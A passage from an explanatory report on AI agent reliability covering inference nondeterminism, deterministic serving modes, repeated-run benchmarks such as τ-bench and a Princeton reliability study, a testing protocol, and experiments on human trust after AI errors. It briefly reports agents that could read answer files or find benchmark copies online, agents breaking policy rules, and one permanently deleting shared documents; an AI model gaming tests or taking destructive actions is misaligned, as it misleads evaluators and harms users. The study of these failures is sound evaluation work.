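| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
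| Lowest and highest accuracy | 93.7%, 94.0% | 94.6%, 94.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, because problems that went from wrong to right offset those that went from right to wrong. A company that tracks only its average score would miss these changes. For Qwen, the answer to one problem in 40 depended on how many other problems the server was handling.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports a small test of GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature. The average was similarly stable, with the model succeeding close to 96% of the time in each of three runs. But for ten of the 43 requirements, the number of valid test cases changed between runs.

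### From one token to a different refund

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on 500 real software problems and found that scores varied between runs as much at temperature zero as at the recommended settings. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero delayed the median first difference between two runs from the 5th token to the 56th. It also reduced the share of problems solved from 31% to 20% with one of the two agent programs they tried. Developers who set the temperature to zero to make an agent more reliable may therefore get one that solves fewer problems and whose results vary just as much.

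One pair of runs shows how a small difference grows. The model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then looked in a single file, put its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The tools can't have caused the split, because it happened before either run had used one.

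Something similar could happen to the refund agent. Suppose a customer ordered her water bottle on 1 March, received it on 20 March and on 5 April asks to return it. The shop allows 30 days from delivery. The agent looks up the order, which adds both dates to the prompt, and the model begins its reasoning about the deadline with "The customer". The two most probable next tokens, "received" and "ordered", are almost tied.

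On a quiet server, rounding makes "received" the more probable next word. The model continues "the bottle 16 days ago", concludes that she is in time, asks her to confirm and calls the refund tool. On a busy server, rounding makes "ordered" slightly more probable. The model continues "the bottle 35 days ago", concludes that she is too late and calls the tool that closes her case.

Rounding changes the outcome here only because the model gave its top options nearly equal probability. A model that had learned the rule well would give "received" nearly all of the probability, and server traffic wouldn't change its choice. The near-tie is therefore the more serious fault. Batch-invariant software would make the agent choose the same option each time, but it wouldn't remove the near-tie.

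At a temperature of 1.0, which some of the newest commercial models require, the server's arithmetic matters even less, because the model would draw "ordered" nearly half the time on any server, busy or quiet. To make such an agent repeatable, the server must also make the same random draws each time by starting from the same number, called a seed.

### What servers and providers offer

Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have optional deterministic modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as beta and lists the models it has been verified on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how to combine the mode with a seed so that the same prompt gives the same text at any temperature. Using a different seed gives a different text.

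The deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM work, within limits. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of the same prompt in normal operation, and one in deterministic mode. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) later tested both programs more strictly by comparing the raw scores for the next token bit by bit, while changing the batch, the way the server split the prompt and its use of the cache. Three of the four deterministic configurations matched in all 784 comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, but none did on Gemma3-4B. vLLM's list of verified models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, which is a reason for developers to take the list seriously. However, a mismatch in the raw scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug.

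*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant code can still give different results on different GPU designs. A company that moves its agent to newer chips may therefore see some answers change.

The main obstacle is slower generation. With ordinary batch-invariant code, a single request that needs deterministic output slows down every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues found that throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to 415 when one request in eleven needed it. Their alternative generates text at full speed and then recomputes it, 32 to 64 tokens at a time, in batches of a fixed shape. If the two versions differ, the server goes back to the last matching token. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

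*CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the batch shape constant from the start, so that the server always adds numbers in the same order. *CoRun* does this by padding small batches. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast code but settles in advance the choices that a server would otherwise base on batch size.

| Method | Reported cost compared with normal operation |
|---|---|
| SGLang's mode, as measured by LMSYS in 2025 | 24% to 55% more time |
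| SGLang's mode, as measured by Xin and colleagues in 2026 | 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token |
| vLLM's mode, as measured by Xin and colleagues in 2026 | 2.8 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Fixed batch shape in *BlockLock* | 5% to 7% more time |
| Detent, as measured by Xin and colleagues | 4% to 17% more time per token |

These tests used different models, hardware and traffic, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The highest figures for the built-in modes come from overloaded servers, where delays build up as requests wait in a queue. The low figures in the last two rows come from the methods' own designers, but they suggest that deterministic output could become possible with little slowdown.

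A company that uses a commercial provider's model has fewer options. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed. OpenAI also returns a code that identifies the server configuration, which may change a few times a year. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says it is "not uncommon" for responses to vary even when both the seed and the code match. According to a developer in a 2025 forum thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, the seed works in only one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. Anthropic offers no seed, as *ToolFailBench* (2026) notes. That benchmark treats its Claude runs as deterministic because the temperature was zero, but the experiments above give good reason to doubt that assumption.

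### Repeatable and still wrong

Deterministic output can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues observe that a server that always returned the same meaningless token would be perfectly deterministic. Similarly, a deterministic mode would not correct a refund agent that always counts from the order date.

Even a fully deterministic server guarantees the same answer only for identical prompts, and the refund agent rarely gets the same prompt twice, because each one contains the date, the order record and everything the customer has typed. If one customer begins with "Hi" and another doesn't, the model computes different scores for the two prompts, and that alone could change whether it chooses "received" or "ordered".

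SGLang lists better reliability and user experience in production among the benefits of its deterministic mode, but gives no measurements of either. In their original announcement, its developers recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, which is easier to justify. If the shop has recorded the prompt, the seed and the tools' results from a failed run, an engineer can replay the run exactly and find the token where it went wrong. She might then reword the policy to make the delivery date clearer. But the new wording also changes the prompt for every other customer, so one successful replay doesn't show that the agent has improved.

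## Benchmarks that run the same task several times

Most agent benchmarks run each task once and report the share that succeeded, so a steady agent and an erratic one can get the same score. Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench, where the water-bottle refund comes from, to repeat each customer-service task several times.

### A simulated customer with one right answer

In the original task, the customer wants to return the water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. Her instructions, which the agent can't see, tell her to choose whichever saves her more money and to ask how much she would save either way. They settle her choice because the grading compares the final database with a single correct one. If she could choose either option, the database could differ between runs even with a perfect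 agent.

A 2023 version of GPT-4 plays the customer. It receives the customer's instructions and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls. Its messages vary from run to run, so the repeated runs test whether the agent can handle small differences in a conversation. If GPT-4 misstates what the customer wants, the run may fail, and that failure counts against the agent even though the agent did nothing wrong.

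The retail version has 115 tasks, and a harder airline version has 50. In one airline task, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changing such tickets but allows cancelling them within 24 hours of booking. The agent has to refuse the change, notice that she booked less than a day ago, and offer to cancel and rebook.

In 2024 GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks in a single run. It succeeded eight times in a row on just under 25% of the retail tasks. With the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about 2%. Even this early agent was therefore dependable on some tasks, though weak on others. Yao and colleagues found that it struggled most with complex reasoning about the database, unusual policy rules and customers who made several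 requests at once.

### Scores on newer tests

Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues did this work, has since extended the test twice. The June 2025 version added telephone support, where the customer also has tools to use. The March 2026 version added spoken conversations and a simulated bank.

In Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), the bank's policies fill 698 documents. A typical task draws on about 19 of them and takes nine or ten tool calls. At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on one run. Even when testers gave the agent the relevant documents, the best score was about 40%, so finding the right policy was only part of the difficulty. A few months later GPT-5.5 reached 37.4%. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists 38.1% for Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 in October 2026 but gives no score for repeated runs.

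CAR-bench, an agent competition, also publishes scores for one run and for three runs in a row.

| Test and model | One run | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o (2024) | 61% | just under 25% (8 runs) |
| Sierra's bank, GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 runs) |
| Sierra's bank, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 runs) |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% (3 runs) |
| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% (3 runs) |

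Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the chance that a success will be followed by successes on all the remaining runs. For the bank, it was 36% with GPT-5.2 and 55% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was both more accurate and more repeatable, but Sierra changed the search tools between the two tests, which may account for part of the gain. On CAR-bench, a company choosing by the single-run score would pick GPT-5.2, which scored one point higher but was less repeatable.

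### The Princeton study

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. A Princeton University study by Rabanser and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to measure the other parts. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was the airline half of τ-bench, cut to 26 tasks. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly.

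Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then changed one thing at a time:

- GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, imitating how people type, with typos, abbreviations and missing words.
- A program interrupted 20% of tool calls with faults such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections.
- Another program changed the format of the tools and their results without changing the content, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
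- After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o also read the records of the runs, looking for broken rules and judging how serious each error was.

### How the scores work

Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is a task's success rate. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds and 0 if half of them do. One failure in five runs lowers its score from 1 to 0.36.

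The study's preprint used the wrong variance formula. The formula is meant for estimating a larger population's variance from a sample, and with five runs it gives a value 25% too large. For a task with four successes, it gave a variance of 0.20, which the team divided by a supposed maximum of 0.16. Subtracting the result from 1 gave a score of −0.25, and the software replaced negative scores with zero. Every task with mixed results therefore scored zero, according to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard. Four readers independently noticed the error, and the June 2026 version of the study uses the correct formula.

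The mistaken scores are still useful. They give every mixed task 0 and every unanimous one 1, so their average is the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. An older dashboard page, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, still lists these averages for 13 agents, ranging from 0.31 to 0.77. The least consistent agent got the same result in all five runs on 8 of the 26 airline tasks, and the most consistent did so on 20. On the other tasks, a customer who asked again could have got a different result.

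Two more scores compare the agent's actions across runs, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by their sequence. Suppose one run of the refund agent looks up the customer, the order and the product and then issues the refund, while another swaps the first two steps. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the first score is 1. For the second score, the software counts how many entries it must change to turn one sequence into the other. It must change two of the four, so the score is 0.5.

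Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when customers rephrase their requests scores 0.9. This measures only the relative loss, so an agent that fails nearly every task can still score 1 if the changed conditions don't lower its accuracy.

Calibration is one minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence ratings would score about 0.5. The Brier score combines the two by squaring the difference between each confidence rating and the outcome.

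The tracker gives these ranges for the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Steady use of time, money and calls | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
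| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier-based score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Runs without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Mildness of violations | 0.39 | 0.88 |

### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is still low and that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it every time. They also found that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action but vary the order, as the second and third rows show. The order may not matter to a customer who gets the same refund whichever look-up comes first, but it matters more to an auditor who has to establish whether the agent checked the customer's identity before opening her account.

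The cost of a run also varies. The scores in the fourth row correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 20% to 40% of the average cost, and the variation is greater on GAIA, where an agent may browse the web at length before it finds an answer.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more between runs. That may be true of the order of actions, but part of the result in outcomes could simply reflect how often weaker models fail. On *Benchmark: GAIA*, the tracker's page for that test, the least accurate agent answers only 12.9% of questions correctly, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 is as high as any agent's in the study because it nearly always fails. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about hard questions, on which weak models fail every time.

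### Tool faults and rephrasing

Most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but some lost a lot when the request was reworded. Rewording had a larger effect on GAIA, where robustness to it ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the airline's tools limit what an agent can do after misreading a request, while on the open web it may start a different search and never return to the right one. They call the overall pattern counterintuitive, because a server failure seems like a bigger disturbance than a typo.

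The comparison with rephrased requests is uneven, and the high scores for faults may partly reflect how few faults reached the agent. In the outline of the code that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the program that causes a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time. If the real code works the same way, the agent sees an error on only 2% of its calls, and a run with ten calls has about a 19% chance of containing one, whereas every rephrased run has a rephrased request.

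In the same outline, a call that ends in a fault never reaches the database. The study doesn't test the more dangerous case for a refund agent, where the refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that sensibly tries again then pays the customer twice.

Some rephrasings may also change the meaning of a request, and an agent shouldn't lose marks for following the changed request as written. In one of the study's examples, a passenger with three checked bags becomes one who has "a few bags with me", which could mean hand luggage. That example comes from a different setting than the main results, but GPT-4o also wrote the rewordings for the main results, and the only filtering that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes formatting and very short texts.

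### Confidence and broken rules

Calibration has clearly improved. Older models gave near-certain confidence ratings to results that were often wrong, while the ratings from recent models, especially Claude models, are closer to their real success rates. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7's ratings were even lower than its success rate. On the airline tasks, however, all the agents were overconfident.

Discrimination has generally risen on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Even on the airline tasks, accepting only the highest-rated runs barely raised the success rate for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 improved more than that, and their gains were modest.

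Discrimination matters more than calibration for a shop that wants to stop checking every refund. In the earlier example, the clerk checked only the 100 doubtful refunds in 1,000, and the agent had flagged 18 of its 20 failures, which gives a discrimination score of about 0.91, counting ties as half. The best agent on the tracker scores 0.75. A shop that relied on agents' own ratings would therefore save less than the example suggests or have to check many more refunds.

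Recent models also break fewer rules. The remaining violations on the airline tasks are mostly wrong amounts in charges and refunds, and serious ones are rare. These figures depend on judgements by GPT-4o, an older model than most of those it assessed, and Rabanser and colleagues list the lack of human validation as a limitation.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main conclusion is that about two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based score. It excludes safety because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

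The tracker's figures support a weaker version of this conclusion, that gains in reliability lag behind gains in accuracy but are not small. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and the least accurate on 16.7%. Their reliability scores are much closer, at 0.85 and 0.69. But the most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate, and falls short of a perfect reliability score by about half as much.

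Accuracy and overall reliability also rise together across the 15 agents, with a correlation of about 0.92. The four most accurate agents also have the highest outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. These scores don't fit well with the claim that outcome consistency is low for all agents, which was easier to defend under the old formula. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75%.

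Part of the correlation comes from how the team built the scores. If an agent always claims to be 100% confident, its Brier-based score equals its accuracy, so a third of the overall score rises with accuracy in very overconfident agents. The robustness third, however, is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so it has little room to improve and tends to keep the overall score almost flat. Other measures could make the lag look larger or smaller.

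The clearest evidence that reliability lags accuracy comes from GAIA, where, according to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Reliability improved somewhat on the airline tasks, and GPT-5.5 made a large gain on repeated runs of Sierra's banking tasks. Together, these results suggest that better models do become more reliable, but faster on structured customer service than on open-ended research. The gains also seem uneven across aspects of reliability, and discrimination has improved the least.

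Rabanser and colleagues don't expect agents to reach 100% reliability within three years, though they acknowledge in their summary that extending the trend in a straight line would give that result. They think that going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Narrow tests, one program and faulty answer keys

Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do. Scores can change a lot even when only the medium changes. In *τ-Voice*, a text agent built on GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed between 31% and 51% in good audio conditions. The 26 airline tasks are also a small sample, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for an agent whose five runs always agree. The tracker's average of the two benchmarks gives these 26 tasks as much weight as GAIA's 165.

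The study used only one agent program, or scaffold, for each benchmark. The same group's results on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, show how much the choice of scaffold can matter. On the page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, the model scores 33% with the HAL Generalist Agent and 42% with a second scaffold. With Anthropic's coding program, *Claude Code*, it scores 78%. *CORE-Bench Hard* records that the group declared the test solved after also correcting some grading errors. Rabanser and colleagues used the HAL Generalist Agent, the weakest of the three, for GAIA.

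That program also had faults, which the team fixed for the June version. It failed on every question with a spreadsheet because a software component was missing. Such failures have nothing to do with the model, but they raise the consistency score because they happen every time. Agents could also open a file that contained the correct answers or find copies of GAIA online. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked the common sites.

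Rabanser and colleagues set temperature to zero where they could, to remove sampling, and they warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at a setting chosen for accuracy. Reasoning models, including several of the newest models, don't allow this setting, so they ran at their providers' defaults. If sampling makes results less consistent, the comparison is unfair to these models and exaggerates the lag. The bias may be small, since Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found no such effect on the scores of coding agents.

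Errors in the answer key are the most serious of these problems. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because *SABER* (Cuadron and colleagues, 2025) had reported mistakes in them. The tracker's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the kinds of mistakes. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy did not allow it to cancel. Some requests were ambiguous, and some involved dates that had already passed.

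Yao and colleagues had tried to catch faulty tasks by running each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checking every task that it rarely or never solved. Even so, GPT-4o's 35% success rate on the airline tasks included faulty ones, so bad grading accounted for part of the early finding that agents failed two thirds of the time. In March 2026, Sierra corrected many tasks in all three older versions, with help from audits by Amazon and others.

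When a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that follows the policy is marked as failing on every run. This lowers its accuracy but gives it perfect consistency on that task, and if it is rightly confident, it looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks, accuracy and calibration were better on the sound ones, while consistency and robustness showed no clear change. Repeating a test therefore doesn't reveal a wrong answer key, because every run is graded against the same key.

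### Will consistency follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on more capable models alone to make agents consistent. Current agents are still far from perfect accuracy, and they expect researchers to keep making harder tests as agents improve.

The mathematics supports the objection well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can't fall below 0.36, and at 99% it can't fall below 0.96. On some tests, agents have become accurate enough to be consistent too. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Sierra's telephone-support tasks. Eight runs at that accuracy have at most a 5.6% chance of including a failure, so the agent should succeed in all eight runs on at least 94% of the tasks.

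On the banking tasks, GPT-5.5 still fails more than 60% of the time, and Rabanser and colleagues' reply holds there. A shop should therefore find out which situation it is in. If its agent succeeds on 99% of varied requests, further work on consistency can't gain much, and the severity of the remaining failures matters more. For agents that act alone where mistakes are dangerous, Rabanser and colleagues want accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before they would stop worrying about how an agent fails.

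### A protocol for a product team

A team can build a test of its own product from these methods. For the refund agent it could look like this:

1. Choose about 100 requests from real conversations, and include rare but costly ones such as late parcels, partial refunds and customers who ask for something the policy forbids. Write down the correct final state of the database for each. If two people who know the policy disagree about it, rewrite the request or the policy.
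2. Run each request five times with the same model, prompt and settings that customers get, restoring the database before every run. A temperature of zero is useful for finding a cause, but the main score should come from the real settings.
3. Write three rewordings of each request, have a person confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and run each of them five times too, to separate sensitivity to phrasing from randomness.
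4. Run each request another five times with faults in the tools, and confirm from the records that the agent actually met them. Include a refund that goes through but returns an error.
5. Audit the grader. Read every request that fails on all five runs, because either the agent or the answer key could be at fault. Read a sample of the successes as well, since an agent can reach the right database after skipping the customer's confirmation. Make sure that the agent can't open the file with the answers.
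6. Repeat the whole test whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes.

This comes to 25 runs per request, or 2,500 in all. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of various benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. At that price, the full protocol costs about $4,600. For routine updates, a smaller team could leave out the reworded requests and do the remaining 1,000 runs for about $1,800.

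The report on the results should give more than the average. Suppose that in step 2 the agent succeeds on all five runs of 84 requests, on three of five runs for 10 requests, and on none for the other 6. Its accuracy is 90%. If the team treated the 500 runs as independent, it would calculate a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. But runs of the same request resemble each other, so the team should first work out a success rate for each request and then calculate the margin from those 100 rates:

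$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{100}} = 1.96 \times \frac{0.26}{10} \approx 0.05$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the 100 success rates. The true margin is about 5 points, almost twice as large, so a later version that scores 93% may be no better. The team should also report that 84% of requests succeeded every time, and list the 10 with mixed results separately from the 6 that always failed. An engineer can look for a missing rule behind the 6 consistent failures, and compare successful and failed runs of the other 10 to find where they begin to differ.

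Reports should include the severity of failures alongside these figures. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. The researchers' measure weights each run that breaks a rule by its worst error, from 0.25 for a minor error to 1 for a severe one. A shop could measure severity in money instead, reporting how much each wrong refund cost and how many it couldn't recover. It could list the largest single loss separately so that an average doesn't hide it.

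## Experiments on how trust changes after an error

Repeated-run tests show how often an agent fails, but not how its users react. Researchers study these reactions by letting people watch a system make mistakes and then measuring how much they still trust it. Older experiments use forecasting formulas or simulated question-answering systems. Experiments with agents that send emails or change calendars are recent and small.

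### Betting on a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave its name to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate formula. Its five studies, with 2,367 participants, tested whether seeing the formula make mistakes is one of the causes.

In the largest study, 1,036 people recruited online guessed how US states rank by number of departing airline passengers. They saw a few facts about each state, such as its population rank and number of major airports, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Three groups first practiced on ten states. One made forecasts and learned how far off they were, another saw the model's forecasts and errors, and the third did both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecast or the model's would determine their bonus for one more state.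 An exact forecast earned $1, and each rank of error took off 15 cents.

| What participants saw first | Participants | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 255 | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

The counts come from *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the study's public data. The confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from the original paper.

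Of the people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts, 57% bet on the model, compared with 43% of those who had. Yet the model's average error was about half the participants' own, and betting on it would have earned them 49 cents on average instead of 30. People were much more forgiving of their own errors. About half bet on themselves whether or not they had seen how badly they forecast (49% and 51%).

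In three of the other studies, students played an admissions officer and forecast how well business school applicants had later done. The human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, but once again, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. This also happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so attachment to one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts. The model did better than the human for 83% of them, but the group as a whole was still among the least likely to choose it.

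The effect is real but moderate. In the airline study, 43% of people who had watched the model make mistakes still bet on it. An earlier version with 410 participants found no significant effect among people who had seen the model win (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger version partly because some similar studies had given weaker results, and it found a significant effect in this group too (p = 0.002).

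The forecast errors also differ from an agent's occasional failures. A forecast is nearly always off by some amount, so participants saw a series of small misses rather than a long run of successes followed by a failure.

### People who prefer an algorithm's advice

In the control groups of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people chose the model more often than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers often wrongly cite this work as showing a general distrust of algorithms.

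Logg and colleagues measured how far people move towards advice. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and all received the advice "163 pounds" before they could revise their guess. Some believed that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Someone who moved from 143 to 153 pounds, half the distance to the advice, would score 0.5. The average score was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people, a small to medium effect (*d* = 0.42 standard deviations). The result was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) or whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26).

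Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice, but participants preferred the algorithm's. Researchers evidently believed in algorithm aversion more than the evidence justified. However, the preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

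A more recent paper, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), also found no general aversion to algorithms. People in its experiment judged answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and didn't systematically favour the human answers.

These findings are compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' main result, because the participants who took advice on weights, songs and dates never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People may trust an algorithm more than a person at first, yet lose that trust faster after a mistake.

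*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) more directly challenges the idea that seeing errors generally reduces trust. Its 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. In half of the experimental conditions, participants then learned what the couple had decided, so they could see the AI's mistakes. On average, these participants followed the AI more than those who weren't told the outcomes.

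In the same data, however, participants who had followed the AI's advice and found it worse than their own first guess trusted the AI significantly less on later couples and often moved away from its advice. Seeing a system's record can therefore raise trust overall while particular errors lower it. Participants in the airline study also had to accept or reject the model completely, while those in the dating study could move part of the way towards the AI's answer. A user who stops delegating to an agent after an error is closer to the airline case, and one who checks its work more carefully is closer to the dating case.

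### Five confident errors in a betting game

Neither experiment followed trust for long after an error. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) did, using a betting game of 60 questions. For each question, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and immediately learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers or look them up.

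A program simulated the AI, choosing at random whether each answer was right and how confident the AI would appear. On ordinary questions the answer was right 70% of the time. Right answers were shown with 45% to 85% confidence and wrong ones with 20% to 55%, so confidence was a good guide to correctness.

The control group saw 60 ordinary questions. Another group saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, and then 45 more ordinary questions. After the five errors, this group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group (p < 0.0001). It also judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89% in the control group. A separate comparison of each person's bets before and after the errors showed a drop of 1.4 cents.

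Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. All amounts are in cents.

| Confident errors | Change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
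| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Trust recovered very slowly. People who had seen five confident errors bet no more after question 40 than before it, although by then they had seen at least 25 ordinary questions in a row. Their bets were lower, but they again became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, judging 90% correctly after question 40 compared with 86% before.

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets (p = 0.24), which counts against the idea that one failure is enough to destroy trust. One error may still reduce trust, since the estimated drop was half a cent, about a third of the drop after five errors. With only about 30 people per group in the main comparison, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

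The control group's AI was wrong on about 18 of the 60 questions, yet bets rose during the game. Participants had learned when to expect a wrong answer. They judged 89% of the answers correctly, close to the roughly 91% possible for someone who knew exactly how the program assigned confidence. This fits the earlier calculation in which a refund agent that flagged its doubtful cases was worth much more than an equally accurate one that didn't.

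The design can't show how much of the damage came from the wrong answers, because the five errors also came with misleading confidence and no group saw five extra errors with low confidence. Another group saw five right answers with a confidence of only 10% to 40%, and its bets also fell, though less. Misleading confidence therefore does some harm even when the answers are right.

The bets also measure trust only indirectly. Participants could bet 10 cents that an answer was wrong, so a large bet shows that they felt able to judge the AI, not that they believed it.

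In another experiment, the game mixed trivia with mathematics, and the confident errors affected only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. If the same happens with agents, a mistake with a refund could make a customer less willing to let the agent change her delivery address. But the participants had little reason to think that the AI's mathematics and trivia answers came from separate systems, so some caution about both was reasonable.

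### Agents that act without asking

An agent can do something its user can't undo, which is a more serious risk than losing a few cents on a wrong answer in a betting game. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes and rated each task from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

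| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
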